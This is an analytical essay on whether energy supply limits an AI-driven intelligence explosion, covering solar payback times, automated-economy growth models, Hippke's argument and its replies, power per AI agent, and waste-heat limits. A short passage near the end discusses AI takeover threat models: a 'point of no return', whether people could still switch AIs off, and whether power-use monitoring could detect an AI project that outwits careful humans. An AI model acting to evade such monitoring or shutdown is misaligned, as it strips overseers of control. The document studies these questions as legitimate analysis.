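Energy is the slowest sector in both columns. With fossil fuels, it is only a little slower than machine tools, and making energy entirely free would raise the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, shortening the doubling time from 7.2 months to 5.5. With solar power, electricity takes 20 times as long to pay back as any other industry in the table, and it alone limits growth to 0.64 a year.

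These rates are not much higher than the 0.69 a year at which AI's power use is already growing. An economy running on today's solar panels could not sustain that growth once AI used most of its electricity, however many robots it had. An economy running on fossil fuels could, but its carbon emissions would climb just as fast. Growing fourfold would use up most of the world's oil reserves, though coal and gas would last much longer.

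### A solar grid built to last one year

Manufacturers design solar panels to survive about 25 years outdoors, and most of a panel's weight is there to make it last that long. This durability is wasted in an economy that doubles every few months. If the number of panels doubles every four months, the original ones make up only an eighth of the total after a year. Thinner panels that wear out sooner would take less energy to make and let the whole system grow faster.

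Binder's series includes a design for a grid that has to last only one year:

1. **Panels.** The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which a machine unrolls on the ground and fastens with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light very well, turn sunlight into electricity. Each is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. In a sunny place, sunlight averages 200 W per square metre. At 25% efficiency and with a fifth lost to dust, heat and wiring, the panel delivers 40 W. It takes 4.1 MJ to make, so it pays back in 1.2 days.
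2. **Wiring.** Copper cables take the current to a converter in the middle of each hectare, which raises the voltage. This adds about half a day.
3. **Storage.** Iron-air batteries store energy by turning iron compounds into metal and release it by letting the metal rust. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, while lithium-ion batteries return 85 to 90%. But iron ore costs almost no energy to obtain, and lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material for each joule stored.
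4. **Transmission.** Aluminium lines on steel towers carry the power 1,000 km.

The full system has a payback time of 10.4 days. Panels account for 1.8 days (rather than 1.2, because extra panels make up for losses in the batteries and lines), storage for 2.0, and the wiring, converters and lines for 6.6. Without the long line, the payback time falls to 4.3 days, and with a 3,000 km line it rises to 28, so distance matters more than the panels do. AI developers could save a lot of energy by putting data centres next to the panels.

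A payback time of 10.4 days would allow doubling every 7.2 days if factories took no energy to build. Normally, building a factory adds little to the energy needed per product, because the energy used to build it is spread over decades of output. But in a fast-growing economy, most factories are new. Their average age is 1/g at a growth rate of g, so the energy used to build each factory is spread over fewer products.

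For aluminium, a smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and the metal it makes in a year takes about 62. It therefore needs 16 days to process as much energy as went into building it. Call this number B. If the aluminium itself adds t days to the grid's payback time, then aluminium and smelter together add t × (1 + B × g). Adding up all 36 processes in the design gives a payback time of

T = 10.4 + 154g

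with T in days and g in growth per day. Since g can't exceed 1/T, the fastest growth satisfies 154g² + 10.4g = 1. The answer is g = 0.054 a day, which doubles the grid every 13 days.

Building the factories and processing the materials also takes time, which lengthens the doubling time to 16 days. At that speed, the seven doublings from 30 GW to the world's present electricity output would take less than four months.

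### How much of the design is real?

Nobody has mass-produced the perovskite film. Laboratory cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency, so 25% is plausible, but the panels would also have to survive outdoors for a year in thin plastic. Durability would matter less while the grid was growing quickly. If the panels failed after three months, a grid that doubled every 16 days would by then have grown about fiftyfold, and replacing the first panels would take a small share of production. Once growth stopped, short lives would be a much bigger problem, because the whole grid would need replacing several times a year.

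One of the battery's catalysts has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests, far less than a year (8,760 hours). The design doesn't depend on this catalyst either, because simpler ones could replace it, though they would lower the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%.

The estimates for the factories are weaker. AI models helped to design the grid, and one of them estimated each factory's weight and construction time. In these estimates, most of the factories are between one and six times lighter than the equivalent industry's equipment today, and the trucks that deliver the materials are 19 times lighter. But when the calculation uses today's equipment throughout, the grid still doubles in 32 days before any delays. The conclusion that energy alone would allow doubling in about a month is therefore much better supported than the 13-day figure.

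Materials become a limit later. The table compares the materials the design needs for 100 TW, about five times the world's present energy use, with known reserves. The last column shows how much power could be built before those reserves ran out.

| Element | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Known reserves (million tonnes) | Reserves run out at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caesium | 0.31 | 0.19 at most | 60 TW |
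| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 26 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88 | 980 | 1,100 TW |

AI's power use would have to double eleven times from 30 GW to reach 60 TW. There are ways around the first two limits, since seawater contains enormous amounts of iodine and perovskites without caesium should be possible. Mining speed is a more serious problem. A new mine now takes 7 to 15 years to open, and reserve figures are no evidence that robots could open one in weeks.

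Smaller machines might double even faster. Some algae double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances. Nanotechnology, the third of Davidson and Hadshar's stages, would still need batteries and power lines, which account for most of the energy the design requires. It might double in several days, but only if the power were used where it was generated.

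### The first doubling is the slowest

People will have built the factories that make the first robots and the power stations that supply them. Binder's series also models how the American economy would get from its present state to rapid growth once AI and robots can do all human work. In the model, a planner decides how much each of 71 industries should produce and invest, without letting anyone's living standards fall.

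In the model, machinery and metals double within months, because the present economy makes little of them compared with what rapid growth would need. Electricity grows much more slowly because it is already a large industry, which leaves less spare production to redirect towards it, and because power stations need a lot of equipment. Binder expects electricity supply to take about four years to double and another two to double again. Tearing down offices and shops for their materials would save a few months at most.

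Perfect planning is unrealistic, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If only 30% of output went into investment and new equipment took a year to start working, electricity would still double within seven years. In a simpler model, investors put a fixed share of national income into a fully automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. The economy doubles in about five years if that share is 13%, and in about twelve if it is 0.1%. Investing 130 times less adds only about seven years because the automated sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output.

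To double its average electricity output of 517 GW in four years, America would have to add about 130 GW a year. It now adds barely 15 GW of firm capacity a year. Data centres would get only part of the new power, because smelters and machine shops would also need a great deal.

Robots might be scarce at first. In the version of the model with round-the-clock factories, the United States has more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that output of robots of all kinds has been doubling about every three years. Makers of precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, can supply enough for roughly 500,000 humanoid robots a year, about 30 times as many as companies now build. Four years at that rate would give two million. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise, and automated industry would use many machines that aren't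 humanoid. But Epoch AI also notes that output can't grow much faster than it does now until new factories open.

For at least its first few years, an intelligence explosion would therefore have to run on power stations built by people. Software gains could come well before the robots. If they took AI to superintelligence within a year or two, robot-built power stations would arrive too late to matter. If software progress stalled for lack of power, the stall might last several years, until automated industry got going.

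### Delays, permits and slower industries

The growth rates in Binder's series are upper limits, because anything the calculation leaves out can only slow growth. A doubling time of 16 days therefore means only that energy doesn't rule out growth that fast. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood".

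The series assumes that permits take no time. If energy is spent τ days before a panel starts working, the formula can account for the delay by multiplying the effective energy needed by e^(gτ), because that energy could have gone into panels that were already producing. The table applies this factor to the grid with 1,000 km lines but leaves out the grid's other delays.

| Wait between using the energy and first power | Doubling time |
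| --- | --- |
| None | 13 days |
| One month | 24 days |
| Six months | 63 days |
| One year | 100 days |
| Five years | 11 months |

A one-year wait makes growth almost eight times slower, but the grid still doubles every 100 days. With a five-year wait, about as long as the quickest new reactor took to build, the grid would still keep up with AI's present growth. Growth stays this fast despite long delays because making a panel takes so little energy that a solar field can generate enough to replace itself many times over.

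Developers could avoid the delay by getting permits before they use any energy. But if capacity doubled every 16 days, an application made six months ahead would have to cover about 2,700 times the area already in use. The design needs roughly 38,000 km² for each terawatt, a little less than the area of Switzerland, all under a continuous sheet of plastic that contains lead. Many governments would refuse, which would stop construction rather than just slow it.

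Binder replies that regulation is unlikely to stop growth everywhere. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in another, and a country that allowed them would soon be far richer than one that didn't. This argument is reasonable for the long run but less convincing for an intelligence explosion that lasts a few years, because a permissive country with plenty of desert would still have to import its first advanced chips and the machines that make them.

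AI's own power use is a smaller obstacle. If data centres used half of the grid's output, that output would double every 21 days instead of every 13.

Other industries are a much bigger constraint. The grid needs machine tools, steel and vehicles, and the factories that make these need one another's products. Even if energy were free, the whole automated economy would double only every 5.5 months with current methods. A grid that generated the energy used to build it within ten days would allow almost as much growth as free energy, but it couldn't keep doubling every two weeks while the industries supplying it doubled about twice a year. The grid could grow faster than those industries for a while by taking a growing share of their output.

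Those industries could also speed up. Binder's series estimates that the whole economy could double every four to eight months using existing and older methods chosen to suit cheap labour and expensive equipment. American industry has spent seventy years replacing workers with machines, which raised output per worker but made its factories slower to reproduce. With robots supplying the labour, industry could return to some of the older methods. For sustained growth, a doubling time of several months has much better support than one of a few weeks. If each doubling takes six months, seven doublings take three and a half years.

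Computer chip production may be the slowest to expand. Binder finds that chips and robots would be such a small part of an automated economy that even a tenfold increase in their cost would hardly affect its growth. But this finding counts only the chips needed to run the machines. AI research during an intelligence explosion would also use as many chips as it could get, and their supply chain is long and harder to analyse than that of solar panels. Power supply could therefore grow faster than the supply of chips to use it.

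### Are land and energy fixed?

Economists' more general objection to explosive growth is that if production needs something that investment can't increase, such as land, adding more robots brings smaller and smaller gains. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists energy, along with land and capital, among the inputs that might be hard to build up quickly.

They set out a model in which output is

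Y = A × K^β

K is everything that investment can increase, including AI workers, and A is productivity, which research improves. If production needed only K, β would be 1, because doubling K would double output. Fixed inputs make β smaller, but research makes up for some of this. If a 1% increase in research raises productivity by r%, growth accelerates whenever β + r is greater than 1. Erdil and Besiroglu take r = 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues' work on the American economy, so growth accelerates as long as β is above 0.68.

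If land and energy were both fixed and this reduced β to 0.9, the sum would be 1.22 and growth would still accelerate. But the model assumes that more of one input can always make up for less of another, which is often false for energy. The chemistry of smelting requires a certain amount of electricity for each tonne of aluminium, however many robots are added. If most production were like that, a fixed energy supply would cap output, whatever the value of β.

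So the objection depends on whether energy is fixed. Sunlight and land are fixed, but people or robots can build more panels, and payback times show that panels produce far more energy than they take to make. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who appeal to physical limits or fixed inputs rarely calculate how much growth these would allow. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and define explosive growth as 30% a year, or doubling every 2.6 years.

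On Binder's figures for electricity, the first doubling would fall short of 30% a year, at about 19%, and the second would exceed it, at 41%. Ores will get poorer as mining expands, and Binder's series estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines may need two or three times as much equipment per tonne. That would lower a growth rate of 0.79 a year by only about 0.02, because mining is a very small part of the economy. Binder expects only oil to run truly short.

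Work that robots can't do would be another fixed input. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold, or just over four doublings, before running out of workers. That growth would take longer in practice if the remaining tasks needed rare skills, such as repairing high-voltage equipment.

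Some economists doubt that AI will automate physical work nearly this much. The podcast Justified Posteriors discussed a model that divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical one. Each depends on the other, so output levels off even if intelligence becomes infinite. This doesn't contradict the input-output results, which assume that robots can do the physical work. If they can't, AI could at most help expand its own power supply by directing human builders well. Even the tenfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar hope for from that stage would be only slightly more than three doublings.

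## If energy did set a ceiling, how capable could AI be beneath it?

AI's energy use must eventually stop growing, however fast robots could build power stations, because nothing physical grows forever. The key question is whether AI's capabilities would level off slightly or far above those of the best human researchers.

### Hippke's argument

Michael Hippke argued on LessWrong, in *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, that rising energy costs would probably end the growth before a singularity. The argument rests on two assumptions:

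1. **Computing has a minimum energy cost.** Hippke takes the Landauer limit as binding, dismisses reversible computing as impractical, and arrives at a price of about 1 euro for 10^22 operations.
2. **Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing behind it.** Splitting a job between machines never works perfectly, because some steps have to wait for others. If a twentieth of a job has to happen in sequence, no number of machines can speed it up more than 20-fold. Running a chip faster raises its power use with the square of its speed. Better algorithms help, but only until they reach a limit of their own.

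Hippke gave the first assumption a 90% chance of being true and the second about 80%. If they are independent, the chance that both hold is about 72%. In Hippke's example, an AI with an intelligence of 200 "points" runs on 1 kilowatt, and a few more points might take ten times the power.

The price in the first assumption, 1 euro for 10^22 operations, is not a physical limit. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, 1 euro buys 3.6 × 10^7 joules, so that price implies an efficiency of 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/J. This is almost exactly the ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated for ordinary chips, but the Landauer limit for 16-bit operations is about 60,000 times higher. One commenter made a similar objection and gave the price less than a 1% chance of being a fundamental limit.

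Computing would be cheap even at Hippke's price. A training run of 10^30 operations, ten thousand times as many as a recent leading model took, would use 100 million euros' worth of electricity. Spread over 100 days, it would draw about 400 megawatts, which is less than many data centres now under construction will use. So the argument depends almost entirely on the second assumption.

Good evidence supports that assumption. In the LLaMA data that Ho, Denain and colleagues analysed, ten times the computation added 0.39 units of capability, about two thirds of the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. At that rate, the seven doublings needed for AI's power use to match the world's present electricity output would add about one and a half times the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Hippke is right that more power on its own brings modest gains. But in the same data, better algorithms added about 0.3 units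 a year to the capability of leading models, with no extra computation. The argument works only if algorithms stop improving soon, and Hippke says only that they will stop at some point.

### What the replies said

One commenter agreed that growth would break down eventually but asked why that should happen before a singularity. The commenter would still call it a singularity if AI improved itself for a week, stopped after ten doublings beyond human intelligence, and could then outclass people in every field for a dollar an hour. Another commenter pictured an S-shaped curve with humans near the bottom, and doubted that it would matter to us whether the top was a million or a billion times higher.

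Ten doublings is a factor of 1,024, but the commenter doesn't say what would double. If the commenter means computing, energy probably allows it. Raising AI's power from 30 GW to 1 TW would multiply computing by 33, and the efficiency gains still open to ordinary chips would multiply it by about 54, for a combined factor of about 1,800. On the LLaMA figures, though, 1,024 times the computation would bring only about two improvements the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. That would be a big gain, but hardly "ten doublings of intelligence", and anything more would have to come from software or from running many more copies.

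Hippke answered that nobody knows whether minds much more intelligent than ours are possible. Evolution has produced human IQs of roughly 50 to 200, and the scale might continue a thousandfold or level off at 210. The reply was that humans are unlikely to be near any limit, because evolution had many priorities besides intelligence, a narrow range of materials, and no way to undo early mistakes such as the backward wiring of the retina. A commenter also pointed out that gorillas have 9.1 billion cortical neurons and humans have 16.3 billion, yet a human is worth far more than twice as much to an economy. Language and culture explain some of that difference, so the comparison doesn't show what another doubling of neurons would do. More direct evidence comes from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge has acknowledged that Claude far surpassed him in the final stages of the proof, so in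 mathematics at least the limit is above professional level.

AI could also matter without being smarter than people. One commenter thought a machine with peak human ability would be transformative if it ran a thousand times faster. Under Hippke's square rule, speeding up a 1-kilowatt AI a thousandfold takes a million times the power, or 1 GW. Thirty gigawatts would run thirty such AIs, each doing a thousand years of thinking in a year. Chips can't run a thousand times faster, so developers would have to run the work in parallel instead, which isn't possible for all of it.

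The existence proof that uses the least energy came from a commenter, who noted that the brain of a 20-year-old with an IQ of 200 has used about 3 megawatt-hours. The commenter put the cost at $30 at most, but at ten cents a kilowatt-hour it is $300. Hippke objected that the brain also starts with about 700 megabytes of genetic information, which took evolution millions of years and a great deal of energy to produce. The commenter replied that writing 700 megabytes at the Landauer limit takes about 6 picojoules, however long it took to discover what to write. Both are right. Physics doesn't require much energy to train a brilliant mind, but developers don't have the equivalent of the genome and are using energy to search for it.

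### How many AI workers would a power supply run?

A limit on power also limits how many AIs can work at once. AI's 30 GW would run 30 million workers at 1 kilowatt each, or 300,000 at 100 kilowatts each. Most measurements of power per worker from 2026 are close to 1 kilowatt or well below it.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, gave 50 software tasks to an agent that had a server with two graphics chips to itself. The server ran a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters, and drew 1,406 W on average. Each task used about 0.83 kilowatt-hours, equivalent to 35 minutes at that power. Much of this energy was wasted because the graphics chips were nearly idle whenever the agent ran tests or searched files. When the same server handled about 20 chat requests at once, it drew 1,375 W, or about 70 W per request.

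Companies that sell access to AI share their chips in this way. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real coding sessions to measure how many agents a system can serve before they become too slow. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, NVIDIA reports 2,600 agents per megawatt on H200 chips and 61,400 on the newer GB300, or 385 W and 16 W per agent. These figures include only the graphics chips and their memory. Multiplying by 2.5, Epoch AI's allowance for everything else in a data centre, gives roughly 1 kW and 40 W. These results may exaggerate the gap between the chips, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s.

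| Power per agent | Basis | Agents on 30 GW | Agents on 1 TW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 kW | Pessimistic assumption | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1.4 kW | One agent alone on a server, before cooling | 21 million | 710 million |
| 1 kW | Many agents sharing H200s | 30 million | 1 billion |
| 40 W | Many agents sharing GB300s | 750 million | 25 billion |

The true number today is lower than the bottom row suggests, because many chips are older than the GB300, training and experiments take a large share of the power, and the leading closed models may need more energy than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But these figures go out of date quickly. According to The Climate Brink, Google says it cut the energy of a median Gemini prompt 33-fold in a year. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports up to 30 times more output per megawatt from its next generation of chips than from the GB300, though this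 is a best-case figure from the company selling them.

An AI agent can work 168 hours a week, so 30 million agents can work as many hours as 126 million people with 40-hour jobs. But agents may fail at tasks a competent person could do, and somebody has to check their work.

Counting tasks avoids some of this difficulty. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects published estimates of AI's energy use and gives 150 watt-hours as a reference value for one task delegated to a coding agent. The evidence for that value is thin, because all the database's figures for agents come from Hausfather's and Couch's analyses. If a billion people each use E watt-hours a day, the average draw is E/24 GW. One delegated task a day for each of them would therefore take 6.3 GW, and 30 GW would cover nearly five tasks each.

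For an intelligence explosion, the number of AI agents should be compared with the number of people who improve AI. If 100,000 people do this work, even the 300,000 agents in the top row would outnumber them three to one, and each would work four times as many hours. Researchers would not be scarce at any of these power levels, but computing for their experiments might be.

### Could an inefficient machine undercut a minimum wage?

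One reply to Hippke was that even if a computer were 10,000 times less energy-efficient than a brain, its electricity would cost less than the minimum wage in many countries. The table shows a check of this claim for a brain that uses 12 W.

| Times less efficient than a brain | Power | Cost per hour at 5 cents/kWh | At 10 cents | At 20 cents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.2 kW | $0.06 | $0.12 | $0.24 |
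| 1,000 | 12 kW | $0.60 | $1.20 | $2.40 |
| 10,000 | 120 kW | $6 | $12 | $24 |

The American federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, so at 10,000 times a brain's power, the claim holds only if electricity costs less than 6 cents a kilowatt-hour. Ostrovsky shows inflation-adjusted American prices averaging roughly 15 to 20 cents since 2000. Data centres often pay less than that, but seldom as little as 6 cents. Some estimates put the brain's power at 20 W, which would lower the break-even price to 3.6 cents. The claim is more plausible where wages are high and electricity is cheap, and at 1,000 times a brain's power it holds almost anywhere in the rich world.

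Electricity is also the smaller part of the bill. Epoch AI estimates that servers and buildings cost about $24 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years, with electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that brings the total cost of computing to about 65 cents per kilowatt-hour. The 120-kilowatt machine would then cost $78 an hour, which is too expensive for stacking shelves but less than leading AI companies pay their researchers. At the power levels measured in 2026, cost is barely an issue. An agent that uses 1 kilowatt would cost about 65 cents an hour, and one that uses 40 watts would cost under 3 cents.

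### A halt at a billion brains

A billion human-level AIs at 1 kilowatt each would need 1 TW, or 28% of the world's electricity, which is close to the top of the range Forethought thinks AI's share might reach. In the discussion of Cannell's claims about brain efficiency, one commenter concluded that energy would halt a takeoff at about this point. The commenter reasoned that becoming much smarter than humans would take a massive amount of electricity, so AI would be limited to about a billion brain-equivalents until it could substantially raise the world's energy output. That would give it roughly the collective intelligence of human civilisation, with better coordination. The commenter had previously imagined an intelligence explosion going far beyond that, and called this a significant change of mind.

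The reply was that a halt there would come too late to help, because humans would have passed the point of no return long before anyone devoted a billion brains' worth of computing to AI. "Civilisation with better coordination" also understates what such a system could do. SpaceX's staff use about as much food energy as the same number of 14-year-olds, but better coordination alone doesn't explain why they can do so much more. Cannell attributed the difference to knowledge and training, and agreed that fewer, larger minds with more experience than any human could have a strong advantage. He added that many organisations might build such systems, so the billion brains needn't all be on one side.

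The comparison with SpaceX is a good one because it shows that energy use is a poor measure of ability. The "point of no return" is harder to assess. It depends on what the AIs would try to do and whether people could still switch them off, and we can't work out either from a figure in terawatts. The figure of a billion is also uncertain, because it assumes 1 kilowatt per brain. At 40 W each, the same terawatt would run 25 billion agents.

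The first commenter also saw a safety benefit. If outwitting a team of careful humans takes a great deal of computing, an AI project on that scale would raise electricity use enough for regulators to notice. The other side accepted that nobody can hide a supercomputer from the power company, but had never expected the danger to come from a secret project in a basement. The signal is probably weaker now than at the time of the exchange. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, and a developer that moved a gigawatt of chips from serving customers to AI research would hardly change its electricity use.

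### Waste heat

If people or robots kept building power stations, heat would eventually limit how much energy they could use. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, however efficient the machines are, and the Earth can get rid of it only by radiating it into space.

In *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on the blog Do the Math, UC San Diego physicist Tom Murphy calculates that energy use growing by 2.3% a year increases tenfold every century. At that rate, it would rise from 12 TW to 7,000 TW in under 300 years. Solar panels with 20% efficiency would have to cover all the world's land to supply that much. In a remark quoted in *Energy and Human Ambitions on a Finite Planet* (2022), Murphy says such growth would bring the Earth's surface to boiling point in about 400 years, whatever the source of the energy.

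Problems would start much earlier. The Earth receives about 173,000 TW of sunlight, reflects 30% of it and absorbs the other 121,000 TW. To keep a steady temperature, it has to radiate as much as it absorbs, and the power it radiates is proportional to T^4, where T is the temperature in kelvin. For small changes, that means

ΔT = (T/4) × (extra heat ÷ absorbed sunlight)

The average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, so extra heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight, or about 1,200 TW, raises it by 288/4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.7 °C.

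| Extra heat | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Doublings from AI's 30 GW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 TW (all human energy use today) | 0.02% | 0.01 °C | 9.4 |
| 1,200 TW | 1% | 0.7 °C | 15 |
| 4,900 TW | 4% | 2.8 °C | 17 |
| 12,000 TW | 10% | 7 °C | 19 |
| 220,000 TW | 180% | 85 °C (boiling) | 23 |

The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds and the melting of reflective ice. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 W per square metre and probably warms the surface by about 3 °C. 1,200 TW spread over the whole planet is 2.4 W per square metre, so by that comparison the eventual warming would be nearer 1.8 °C. That would be serious, but a heat limit at this level would not keep AI close to human ability, because 1,200 TW would run 1.2 trillion agents at 1 kilowatt each, or 150 for every person alive.

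### How soon could heat matter?

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculated when waste heat would bring the surface to 100 °C, which they call the Kelvin limit. If energy use grows at a rate r, the time left is

t = (1/r) × ln[(P/D) × ((T₂/T₀)^4 − 1)]

P is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, D is humanity's present energy use (633 exajoules a year, or 20 TW), T₀ is the Earth's present temperature and T₂ is 373 kelvin. The logarithm is about 10. If energy use grows 1% a year, the limit is therefore 1,000 years away, and at 15%, the rate they assume for AI, it is 67 years away.

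David Rosenthal's commentary, *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), points out that 67 years is an upper bound, because people couldn't survive on a planet anywhere near boiling. But the calculation applies a growth rate for data centres to all the energy people use. Data centres drew an average of only 55 GW in 2025. If that grew by 15% a year, it would take about 106 years to reach the same limit.

The 15% is far below the recent growth of AI's power use, which has been doubling every year. At that pace, AI would reach 1,200 TW in 15 years and the Kelvin limit in 24. This arithmetic supports the prediction in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) that heat will be AI's main bottleneck within decades if computation keeps growing exponentially. But the prediction depends heavily on that growth continuing. The first seven of the fifteen doublings would use up the world's present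 electricity output, and the other eight would require more than 300 times as much generation as exists now.

Heat is therefore irrelevant to a software-only explosion and would matter only late in an industrial one. If robots doubled AI's power supply every six months, it could grow from 30 GW to 1,200 TW in under eight years, and people would then have to decide how much warming to accept. Raising the share of sunlight the Earth reflects from 30% to 30.7% would offset the heat from all 1,200 TW, though it could also change rainfall and other parts of the climate.

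### Why solar power adds less heat

*Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) describes carbon-free energy as only a temporary fix, because further growth would still heat the atmosphere. This is right for fission and fusion, which release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei. A fission plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds 3 joules of heat for every joule of electricity it delivers, two at the plant and one where the customer uses it.

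A solar panel adds heat only to the extent that it is darker than the ground it covers. The ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway, and the electricity turns into heat in a data centre instead of in the soil. For example, if a bright desert receives 200 W per square metre and reflects 35% of it, a panel that reflects 10% absorbs an extra 50 W. If the panel is 20% efficient, it delivers 40 W of electricity, so it adds 1.25 joules of heat per joule of electricity, less than half as much as fission. On dark ground that reflects only 15%, it would add 0.25 joules.

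A limit of 1,200 TW of added heat would thus allow about 400 TW of electricity from fission, or 960 TW from panels in bright deserts. At 40 W per square metre, those panels would cover 24 million km², roughly the area of North America. There isn't that much bright desert, so solar power on Earth would run short of land at about the same time as it reached the heat limit.

Computers in orbit would radiate their heat straight into space. Nachtrieb and Smith call collecting solar power in space the obvious next step, though Smith works for Blue Origin, which wants to launch data centres. The Sun's total output is 3.8 × 10^26 W, more than 50 doublings above AI's 30 GW. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg 1999) describes a trade-off for very large computers. A compact machine is easy to supply with energy but hard to cool, and spreading it out makes cooling easier but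 slows communication between its parts. Light takes about 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit, so computers spread around the Sun could run an enormous number of separate minds but couldn't think quickly as a single one.
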